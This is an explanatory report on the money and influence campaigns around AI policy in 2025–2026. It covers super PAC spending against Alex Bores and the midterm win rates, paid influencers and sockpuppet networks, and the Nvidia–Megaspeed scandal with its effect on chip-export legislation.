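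Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the advertisement false and defamatory, and wrote to the television stations running it. City & State had found that Bores was at Palantir while the company held an ICE contract, but that does not show that he worked on the contract. Bores said that he never had, that he had refused to include immigration work in a separate project for the Justice Department, and that he left the company over its dealings with ICE. City & State pointed out that the controversy over those dealings began well before he left. Think Big offered no evidence that Bores had built anything for ICE, and Vlasto responded by demanding that Bores publish the details of his work at Palantir.

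Vlasto also accused Bores of wanting to put bureaucrats in charge of AI to please his "ideologically motivated doomer supporters". Think Big made that argument only to the press. Think Big's side was open to a charge of hypocrisy because Lonsdale had helped found the company that the advertisement condemned. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to the Republican committee, not to Think Big, but both committees belong to the same network, so the distinction is weak.

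### The polls and the result

In March the two networks gave Transformer polls that contradicted each other:

| Candidate | Public First Action's poll | Leading the Future's poll | Result, 23 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% | 39% |
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% | 35% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | distant third |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% | further behind |

Carson took his poll, which had Bores leading, as proof that the attacks had failed. Leading the Future's poll suggested the opposite, though it put the eventual winner behind three other candidates. A third poll, for Conway's campaign, also had Bores at 11 per cent, and prediction markets strongly favoured Lasher, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Campaigns choose which polls to release, so neither network's figures are good evidence of whether its advertising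 worked.

Independent polls in April showed Bores losing by nine points. In May, the gap was four points or less, and some polls showed him ahead. He lost by four points.

### Counting the money

Published totals for the race vary because they count different committees on different dates. Super PACs have to report large expenditures within a day or two as an election approaches. In February, Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) gave a year-to-date total of $1.22 million in the district, and by 10 June the total had reached $6.47 million. Both totals start in January, so they leave out the first advertisement. The final figure was a little over $8.1 million.

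Spending for Bores rose much faster. The early June figures below come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and the later ones from its post-election count and from news reports.

| Committee | Position | Early June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | against Bores | $4.2 million | over $8.1 million |
| Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | for Bores | $3.0 million | over $13 million |
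| You Can Push Back (Larsen) | for Bores | $1.9 million | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | for Bores | $0.6 million | $2.5 million |

The three committees supporting Bores together spent more than $19 million, bringing spending by both sides to more than $27 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a total of $21.3 million because it counts only the two main networks. Subtracting Think Big's share from that total leaves about $13 million, which matches Jobs and Democracy's spending.

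Other reports credit Public First with about $15 million. The extra $2 million may be money it passed to other committees, as it did in a California race. If so, adding the $15 million to the other groups' spending would count some of it twice. On the day of the vote, Leading the Future said "5 dark-money super PACs" had spent a total of $21 million for Bores, but its statement did not name them. "Dark money" accurately describes only the money such committees receive from Public First Action.

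Much of the super PAC money came from executives, investors and allies of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI itself had given nothing, and Anthropic had barred its gift from election use, so headlines about a battle between the two companies were wrong about whose money it was. Staff at AI companies also gave more than $450,000 to Bores's own campaign. Early June filings show 56 contributions from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000, and 21 from OpenAI employees, worth $57,500, although OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the attacks on Bores.

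### What the race can show

Lasher had several advantages unrelated to AI. He was a protégé of Nadler, who endorsed him, and had been Hochul's policy director. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. When the super PAC entered the race, Lasher's odds on the prediction market Kalshi were 61 per cent and Bores's were 10 per cent. On the eve of the vote, they were 68 and 31 per cent, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

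Bores's chances had therefore tripled while Think Big was attacking him. The attacks may have helped him by making an obscure assemblyman famous, or they may have hurt him less than the $19 million helped. The result fits either explanation, and it doesn't show that safety groups wasted their money, since Bores might have done worse without it.

The race changed little on policy. Lasher supported the RAISE Act and wanted a national moratorium on building data centres. Carson told reporters before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too". In his victory speech, Lasher told both sets of AI donors that he would not take his cues from them.

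The main purpose was probably deterrence. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' election spending, predicted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the winning side would use the result as a message to other candidates. This effect could be real but impossible to measure, because a state legislator who quietly decides not to sponsor an AI bill leaves no record. Leading the Future did not boast, however, and Vlasto's statement after the vote called for "strong and smart guardrails" without mentioning Bores. The campaign also mobilised its opponents, and Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June. Kovacevich doubted that there would be another contest like it, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

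### OpenAI distances itself

OpenAI employees began complaining about the super PAC before the primary. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain the company's connection to the group. On 1 June, the company published its statement that no outside political group spoke for it. OpenAI added that it had never donated to a super PAC or a candidate, and that groups lobbying on AI should not use tactics like astroturfing (paid campaigns that pose as grassroots ones).

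The statement left some things out. Lehane has acknowledged that he advised on setting up Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that people in AI policy also believe he chose Vlasto as its co-leader, and that neither organisation denied this when asked. In May Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, had written to Transformer that four entities funded his work and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt with Vlasto and Moffatt rather than him.

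Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said Lehane was not currently involved. Leamer may have used the company's name to mean Brockman, whose gifts are on the public record. Leamer's messages are evidence of how an insider saw the relationship, but they do not prove that OpenAI paid or directed anyone.

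Leading the Future's positions moved closer to OpenAI's around this time. OpenAI endorsed a strong Illinois safety bill, SB 315, and Build American AI followed. The super PAC also endorsed the RAISE Act, whose author it was spending millions to defeat. Andreessen Horowitz has long opposed such state laws, so the group's two main funders now disagreed about them.

Pressure on Brockman grew after Bores lost. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the autumn Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) cites internal messages and credits the staff with the change. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself in mid-October. That month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics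 was clearly not working.

### Win rates and safe seats

Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won their elections, or 85 per cent. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17, or 59 per cent. Both counts come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

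A win rate is weak evidence of a super PAC's influence unless the races were close. The clearest case in White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) is Fairshake, which advertised 86 wins in 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half its money went to losing candidates. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money, around $10 million, on safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that the AI networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections.

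Leading the Future did badly in competitive races. Its biggest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and a linked committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on her, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), although other counts are nearer $4.1 million. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost. Guardrails Alliance had spent money against both.

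Public First helped Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, win a House seat. It also helped Manny Rutinel, who had championed AI regulation in Colorado's legislature, unseat a Republican. Public First had spent $600,000 against Rutinel's opponent, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and Larsen's committee had spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary. But Public First also put $960,000 into the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, who then lost in a district redrawn to favour his party. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cited, most Republicans backed by either network lost, so the national swing to the Democrats probably explains those results better than AI money does.

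Candidates backed by Leading the Future have not always shared its positions on AI. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids".

Two sponsors of chip bills were also on the ballot. Bill Huizenga, who led the House version of the Chip Security Act, lost in Michigan despite Fairshake's support. Pete Ricketts, the Republican who introduced the Match Act in the Senate, kept his Nebraska seat. Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent, and Public First had spent $263,000 on his primary.

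### What voters said in November

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported that 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. In June, by contrast, Kovacevich had doubted that AI was a priority for voters, and a Blue Rose Research survey had ranked it 29th of 39 issues.

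The exit poll question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how the Democrats who made the most of the issue, including Sherrod Brown, campaigned on data centres. Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio although the crypto industry had spent $64 million to stop him. His win undid the example that Leading the Future had set out to copy. The vote was bad news for candidates close to the industry, but it doesn't show how many people share the safety groups' fear of a catastrophe.

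Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expected members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, replied that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats are four short of that number, which supports his point. Blocking a law also takes fewer allies than passing one, and contributions to safe incumbents may still get the industry a hearing.

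However, Leading the Future's own main goal also needs 60 votes, and the election has made it harder to reach. In November, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the federal AI bill she had worked on with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Her version would override only weaker state laws, so New York and California could keep stricter rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank and plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

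## Paid influencers and fake accounts, 2025–2026

Super PACs must name themselves in their television advertisements, so New York voters could see that Think Big was attacking Alex Bores. Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, paid influencers to make videos, and viewers could not always tell who had sponsored them. Other clients, most still unidentified, apparently paid conservative influencers to praise chip sales to China and attack "doomers". Hundreds of fake accounts insulted lawmakers who wanted tighter export controls.

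Most of the public evidence comes from the journalist Taylor Lorenz and from The Midas Project, the AI watchdog that OpenAI subpoenaed. The Midas Project wants stricter oversight of AI companies, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, worked with Lorenz on one investigation, so the two are not fully independent sources. But much of their evidence is public posts and links that others can check.

### Build American AI's videos

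On 1 April 2026 Melissa Strahle, a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted a video about the need to invest in American AI. She labelled it an advertisement but did not name the advertiser. Lorenz's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* (2026), published by WIRED in May, identified the sponsor as Build American AI. Strahle did not respond to the magazine. The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, then found that her caption had changed to mention a partnership with Build American AI, which independently confirmed who paid.

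In the campaign's first phase, influencers praised American AI in videos about ordinary life, such as family routines and productivity tips. In the second, marketing agencies offered creators sums such as $5,000 for a TikTok video warning about China. In one suggested script, the speaker has just learned that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI, and she worries that China could get her children's data and take American jobs. Agencies encouraged creators to deliver such lines while cooking or looking after children, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Competition with China is real, but the script's warning about data is weak, because a Chinese company's access to a family's data depends mostly on which apps the family uses.

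Direct evidence for the second phase comes from creators who were offered work. Lorenz received an offer, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely. An employee of SM4, the agency running the campaign, told her that it aimed to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress as a danger to Americans. Several other creators described similar offers, and some had refused because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to make their lifestyle videos political. The published accounts do not establish how many creators accepted or what the campaign cost in total.

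The agencies looked for "left-of-center" influencers, according to *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. Naming the sponsor would have mattered most to those influencers' viewers, because the Brockmans, who helped fund Leading the Future, were also major donors to a pro-Trump super PAC.

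OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with the nonprofit Build American AI or the super PAC Leading the Future and had not funded or otherwise supported them. Palantir also denied funding them. Both denials are consistent with Leading the Future's public filings, which do not cover Build American AI's donors.

Build American AI's leaders have worked on similar campaigns before. Nathan Leamer, its executive director, and Jill Barclay, its president, both came from Targeted Victory, the Republican consulting firm co-founded by Zac Moffatt, who helps lead Leading the Future. In 2022 The Washington Post reported that Meta had hired the firm to turn Americans against TikTok. In 2023 Leamer's Digital First Project ran advertisements accusing TikTok of spying on its users. Transformer found that the project was not a legal entity and belonged to a nonprofit that a Targeted Victory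 vice president had set up. More than three-quarters of the nonprofit's spending in 2022 and 2023 went to Targeted Victory. The nonprofit's filings do not show that Meta paid for Leamer's advertisements.

### An invented reporter and two meme accounts

In April 2026 a "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode for comment on a Tennessee AI bill, for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The email already gave the article's title, described the subject in loaded terms and offered only a written interview. Calvin sent it to Johnston, who could find no journalist of that name connected with the site. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026) concluded that AI generated the site's articles, some of which attacked critics of the industry, and linked the site to Targeted Victory.

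Leading the Future replied on X that it had not known about Acutus, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had dropped the vendor. The super PAC did not name the vendor in the reply or explain what the vendor had used the site for.

In June, *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, linked the super PAC to two accounts on X that appeared to be enemies. "Doomers are dumb" began in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed to incorporate in Nevada. The account posted ordinary jokes until October, around the time Build American AI began campaigning in public. It then started to post constantly about AI and to argue with the other account, "Jonathan Doomer", who claimed to have left his job to warn people about the technology. Both accounts had begun posting about AI on the same day.

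The account "Jonathan Doomer" sounded like an extremist. It answered one warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Two weeks later, somebody attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a Molotov cocktail. OpenAI's Chris Lehane and other industry figures blamed the attack on the rhetoric of "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the industry's allies ran the account, they were producing the kind of language they blamed on their opponents.

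The shared starting date is good evidence that one person or team controlled both accounts, since staged arguments attract more attention than a single account can. The link to Build American AI is less certain. Leading the Future's launch drew many people into arguments about AI in the second half of 2025, so an account could have started posting about AI that autumn without working for it. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* stated as fact that the super PAC funded the accounts, but the timing cannot prove this. Leading the Future's explanation about a vendor concerned Acutus, not these accounts.

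### Tracing a campaign through its links

The January 2026 posts against the AI Overwatch Act were hard to trace because investigators had little to compare except their wording. Influenceable, the firm that Model Republic suspected of organising them, has reportedly paid a fee for each post, which need not leave any sign in the post itself. In a campaign against removing soda from food benefits, it offered influencers $1,000 or more a post, along with talking points and pictures of Trump drinking Diet Coke, according to Model Republic. The Texas Tribune (2023) reported that the firm recruited young conservatives to promote films and political causes without disclosing that it paid them.

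Urban Legend, another firm that works mainly with right-wing influencers, pays for each click, sign-up or donation, so it has to count them. Philip Dowdell of The Midas Project used the counting system to trace the firm's campaigns in an investigation that Model Republic published on 16 November 2026.

Suppose an influencer posts a link, shortened with Bitly, to an article praising H200 sales to China. When a reader clicks it, Bitly sends the browser to mycreator.studio, at an address that includes a code for the influencer and the campaign. That site apparently records the click and sends the browser on to the article. The reader sees only the article because both steps take a fraction of a second. A researcher can follow the link one step at a time, read the mycreator.studio address, and search for other posts whose links pass through the same site.

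Websites that count clicks usually count their own visitors. Here an intermediary counted visitors on their way to other people's websites, which makes sense if it was paying for the traffic.

Some of the evidence that Urban Legend runs the intermediary predates Dowdell's work. In 2022 WIRED identified a different address, exc.to, that the firm used in its campaigns, and a creator who used such links confirmed a contract with the firm. Dowdell found that exc.to links had passed through mycreator.studio as early as 2021. Many of the final addresses also contain the tag "urban_legend", and no address lists another source without also including that tag. The firm promised creators fees for "conversions" in terms preserved in an archived copy of its web code from December 2023. Kaya Jones, who had shared more than 100 tracked links, invited her followers to become paid influencers and gave them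 a referral link to Urban Legend.

Urban Legend declined to comment. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* reports that influencers' new links began passing through a different domain the day after The Midas Project contacted the firm. All this is strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns and paid the people who posted the links, even without a record of individual payments.

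### What Urban Legend promoted

Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with these links, most of which had nothing to do with AI. About 6,000 more used other identifiable campaign links, according to TechRadar's *Days after Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned, journalists unearth covert influence operation*. At least two dozen campaigns, each promoting a different web page, concerned AI. More than 80 influencers took part in these campaigns over more than a year, and the last campaign ended on 10 November 2026.

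Most of the AI campaigns either attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and disloyal to the Trump administration, or defended the administration's policy on China and chips. Others opposed regulation or attacked "AI doomers". Three campaigns promoted articles that were cautious about AI. The campaigns that helped Nvidia promoted its letter on open-weight AI, an interview with Huang and the H200 approval. Many of the H200 posts appeared within two weeks of the administration's decision and made the same argument, that Trump was keeping the world's AI on American chips.

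The figure of 80 influencers covers every AI campaign, though Cybernews and TechRadar both gave the impression that all 80 had promoted chip sales to China. Those who did promote the sales had about 14 million followers in total, but people who follow several of them are counted more than once, and many followers never see a given post.

The articles in the campaigns may also have been paid for. Trending Politics, a conservative news site, filed four of its five articles in the campaigns as sponsored. Lyceum, a site that opened in June 2026, published several unsigned policy editorials in its first two months, and Urban Legend's influencers promoted all of them. Upward News, which sells advertisements written as editorials, published an unsigned article in favour of selling Nvidia chips to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours of its publication.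 Readers could therefore see the same sponsor's argument first from an influencer and then on what looked like a news site.

### Who paid Urban Legend?

Donald Trump Jr. and Kash Patel, now director of the FBI, shared the firm's links until November 2024. The firm works for many clients, and some of its campaigns contradict others, so two campaigns that pass through it may have different sponsors with different aims. The attacks on OpenAI make a single sponsor especially unlikely. One of the promoted pages, "Woke AI Exposed", was on the website of Consumers' Research, a conservative nonprofit that campaigns against companies it considers left-wing. Consumers' Research is the obvious candidate to have paid for that campaign, although the link doesn't prove who bought the traffic.

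Build American AI is the only AI group that an influencer named as a sponsor, in one post that disclosed it was an advertisement. The post is good evidence for a single campaign. It would also mean that the nonprofit was using conservative influencers through Urban Legend as well as offering money to left-leaning ones through SM4.

The case against Innovation Council Action, the dark-money group that David Sacks endorsed, is weaker. It depends partly on several campaigns having promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy adviser, who may not have known who was promoting them. In The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I’m an AI Zealot*, Schachtel explained that his reporting on Humans First had concerned "who built the organization", not whether its members were sincere, and by that standard readers have just as much reason to want to know who paid to promote his own articles.

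The group's structure makes that hard to find out. Taylor Budowich, a White House deputy chief of staff until September 2025, runs it. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that Trump's allies had complained that other AI money was not going exclusively to the president's agenda. It also found that the group had created, and later removed, web pages that called worries about AI's safety, energy use and effect on jobs "hoaxes". Budowich earlier used a dark-money nonprofit to spend more than $200,000 on advertisements for Trump's rally on 6 January 2021. The public learned that a supermarket heiress had supplied the money only because a congressional committee obtained his bank records, which he had sued to keep secret.

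Dowdell found no conclusive link between Nvidia and Urban Legend. Nvidia, Build American AI and Innovation Council Action did not respond to requests for comment, according to TechRadar. Nvidia gained from the posts, but so did the administration, which wanted conservatives to accept the H200 decision.

Much of the promotion on this side of the debate was open. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts attacking safety advocates and sorted them into nine arguments, including that effective altruism was a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary. All nine became much more common right after the resignation. The most active accounts included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and the White House, but also commentators with no known industry ties and a few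 left-wing writers who regard fear of AI as marketing.

This is evidence that industry groups helped spread the backlash, but much weaker evidence of coordination, since a post that widely read would have provoked many replies anyway. Johnston also chose the accounts by searching for people who made these arguments, so his sample cannot show what share of all critics had industry ties.

### Fake accounts in Nvidia's defence

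In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence believed Huang had had an affair with a Chinese spy. Dozens of accounts quickly defended him. Six of them pointed out, in nearly the same words, that he had said in May that Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Rubin chips were not going to China.

Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang*, which Johnston published on 10 November, traced the six to a network of more than 400 apparent sockpuppets on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Since November 2025 the network had posted thousands of times on the subject, mostly against export controls. It also played down chip smuggling and attacked Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had argued with Huang in an interview.

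The accounts focused most on Chris McGuire, an export-control proponent at the Council on Foreign Relations. Dozens of them replied to him more than 100 times in a year, and one told him he was "incredibly loud but no substance". Others called Senator Elizabeth Warren "pure evil", replied "Peabrains" to John Moolenaar and the House select committee on China, and questioned Bill Huizenga's competence. One account sent the same message three times in eight minutes to Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, accusing her of lying.

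The accounts' replies to McGuire were unpleasant, but there were only about two a week, and McGuire's posts also attract replies from real people. Nothing in the report shows that the accounts changed a vote or persuaded many readers. They could still have misled lawmakers and their staff about how many ordinary Americans cared about chip exports and opposed the controls.

Together, the signs that the accounts are fake are convincing. They claim to belong to day traders, a nurse's aide, a data scientist and a pencil artist, yet they share phrases and an unusual interest in export licences. X lists about 80 per cent of them as based in the United States but warns that the location may be wrong for nearly all of those, which suggests that their operators hide where they connect from. The network also supports the Rapid Support Forces, a side in Sudan's civil war that the United States has accused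 of genocide. Few genuine Nvidia enthusiasts would take up both causes, but a firm that sells fake support to different clients might well do so.

Johnston attributed the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. The disguised locations, repeated phrases and mixture of causes suggest a hired operation, but they are weaker evidence that it was Israeli, because one run from another country would look the same. Nobody has established who hired the operators to post about chips, and even firmly identifying them would not reveal this.

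An Nvidia spokesperson told The Midas Project that the company had recently become aware of the accounts and was trying to identify their source, but had not yet found it. The statement supports the report that the network exists and implies that Nvidia did not knowingly hire it. A contractor might have done so without telling Nvidia, which is what Leading the Future said happened with Acutus. Shareholders, Chinese buyers and others who gain from chip sales also had a motive.

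Fake accounts have also targeted the industry. In August Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) described a Chinese bot farm that posted about AI raising electricity prices and shared cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. X did not respond to Axios, and it was unclear whether the company would suspend the accounts. The evidence does not implicate American safety groups or show that American opposition to data centres is fake. Similarly, the sockpuppets do not show that Nvidia has no real supporters.

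### Which rules apply

Most of this promotion was probably legal, since the Federal Trade Commission's disclosure rules cover paid recommendations of products, not political messages. Strahle's label gave viewers more information than federal law clearly required. TikTok bars creators from accepting money for political content, but it decides whether a video about competition with China counts as political.

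The law is much stricter about foreign clients. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who try to influence the American public for a foreign government, party or company to register with the Justice Department and label the material they distribute. These disclosures showed that China's consulate in New York had paid $300,000 for influencers to promote the 2022 Beijing Olympics, as Axios' *Inside China’s Olympic influencer campaign* (2022) reported. In 2024 the Justice Department also brought criminal charges against two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT, accusing them of secretly financing a company that paid right-wing commentators. The couple who ran the company lost their right to work in the United States and had to leave, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

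The act would not normally apply to an American company or nonprofit that secretly pays an influencer, even if it hires a foreign contractor to run fake accounts. So who paid for the sockpuppets matters legally, as well as where the operators were. If a foreign government paid, someone may have broken the law, but if the client was American, the accounts may have broken only the platforms' rules.

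Campaign finance law requires a little more disclosure, because a super PAC must report the firms it pays. But Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarised in October. A filing that names only one of these companies does not show which consultants, advertisers or influencers ultimately received the money. A watchdog group alleges that this violates Federal Election Commission rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

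The people involved have made changes in response to the influencer and sockpuppet reports, but no regulator is known to have acted. Strahle's post now names its sponsor, and Leading the Future dropped the vendor that had used Acutus. Urban Legend's links moved to a new domain, which will make its next campaigns harder to trace.

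## The Nvidia scandal and the defence bill, October–December 2026

The accounts that defended Jensen Huang in November 2026 were reacting to reports that linked him to a suspected Chinese spy. Senators had already added three bills on chip exports to their defence package when the scandal broke, and it gave the bills new force. Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the package in mid-July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Chip Security Act, aimed at smuggling, and the Match Act, aimed at allied countries' chipmaking machines, were added the same month. On 23 September, while Trump was meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with Xi, Roll Call reported.

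A week later, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were lobbying the administration to strip or soften the chip provisions. Mills writes for a minor news site, but the claim is consistent with the industry's other lobbying. ITI, a trade association to which Nvidia belongs, had just asked Congress to remove all three bills.

The House was the bigger obstacle because its defence bill contained none of the three measures. It had passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version over the war with Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). House and Senate negotiators would therefore decide whether the final bill included the measures.

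### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore that was a major customer of Nvidia. US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, a Chinese intelligence asset who was close to Jensen Huang. The two are not related. An NPR report, published by KIOS as *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), described the officials' claim more cautiously, saying that she had been in contact with a Chinese spy agency.

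On 8 November Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her in a message to employees, and Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. Trump said Huang had told him he had "absolutely no idea" she was a spy. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is a legitimate company that follows the law, according to the Hindustan Times.

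Nvidia's spokesman pointed out that the company had stopped new shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, while the Commerce Department had still not blacklisted it. That is a fair criticism of the department. But Nvidia cut off this major customer within about two months of dismissing Anthropic's smuggling warnings as "tall tales", so someone at the company had probably begun to take the risk of smuggling seriously.

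The Commerce Department's own conduct became part of the scandal. According to The New York Times, its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, so the sequence doesn't show that Nvidia's lawyers caused the transfer or that the transfer helped Megaspeed. House Democrats began looking into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions.

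Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List on 23 November, 17 months after Nvidia's cut-off. The Justice Department has also sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible smuggling, some of them months old by early December and others weeks old. A person familiar with the matter told NPR that Nvidia was cooperating and that investigators did not view it as a target.

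### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned as chief executive and as a director on 12 November, while the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value over the next few days. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors to change their minds, and the board had reinstated him by 23 November.

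Trump's intervention mattered for export policy because his administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Five Democratic senators, including Warren and Ron Wyden, said Americans "deserve to know why" he had stepped in. Trump may have had reasons unrelated to China, since a president may well worry when the country's leading chip company loses $1 trillion in value. He was also close to Huang, and Nvidia had given $25 million towards his White House ballroom. These facts show that Huang had unusual access to the president, but not what Trump wanted from Huang's return.

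The reinstatement intensified the dispute in Congress. Schumer cited it the same day as a reason to act on chip exports, according to Kasanmascheff.

### The licensing records

On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records of the licences the Commerce Department had granted for chip sales to China. By 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. Tencent had permission to buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, together about a quarter of the total. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

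Twelve days earlier, The New York Times had reported that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them. Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's armed forces. Such ties can be loose, and being on the Pentagon's list does not prove that the army uses a company's computers. The administration had promised to sell only to "approved customers", but the records suggest that approval was fairly easy to get.

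None of the chips had shipped as of May. Later H200 sales in China were a tiny share of Nvidia's revenue. On an earnings call in November, Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s to China under licence. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, was running the company at the time.

The records therefore show how much computing power the administration was willing to let China buy, not how much China received. The small number of deliveries is poor evidence that American safeguards worked, because the Chinese government had itself restricted some of the purchases.

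Mast released the records while he was trying to get his own bill, the Overwatch Act, into the defence package, and they supported his case for it. The original version would have required Commerce to send his committee each application before approving it.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Commerce issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting computing power they could not legally buy. The rule took effect three days later. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

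Take a Malaysian company that wants several thousand Blackwell chips so that it can rent them to an AI developer in Shenzhen. Under the old rules it could buy the chips and rent them out. The new rule adds checks at three points:

- Shipments of advanced chips and servers to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, according to HeadTopics' *Congress moves to scrutinize Nvidia, AI safety after midterms shift Washington mood*.
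- Shipments to data centres in other countries need one if the exporter knows that the chips will supply more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies.
- An operator that already has the chips can need a licence before it starts selling significant computing power to a company with its headquarters in China.

The weakest part is probably the reliance on what the exporter knows, because a developer that rents through a front company can hide its identity from both the chipmaker and the government. The third check also depends on foreign companies reporting their own customers, or on American officials finding out about them. Small rentals remain legal, which may not matter much for training the largest models but could help a company that only wants to run one.

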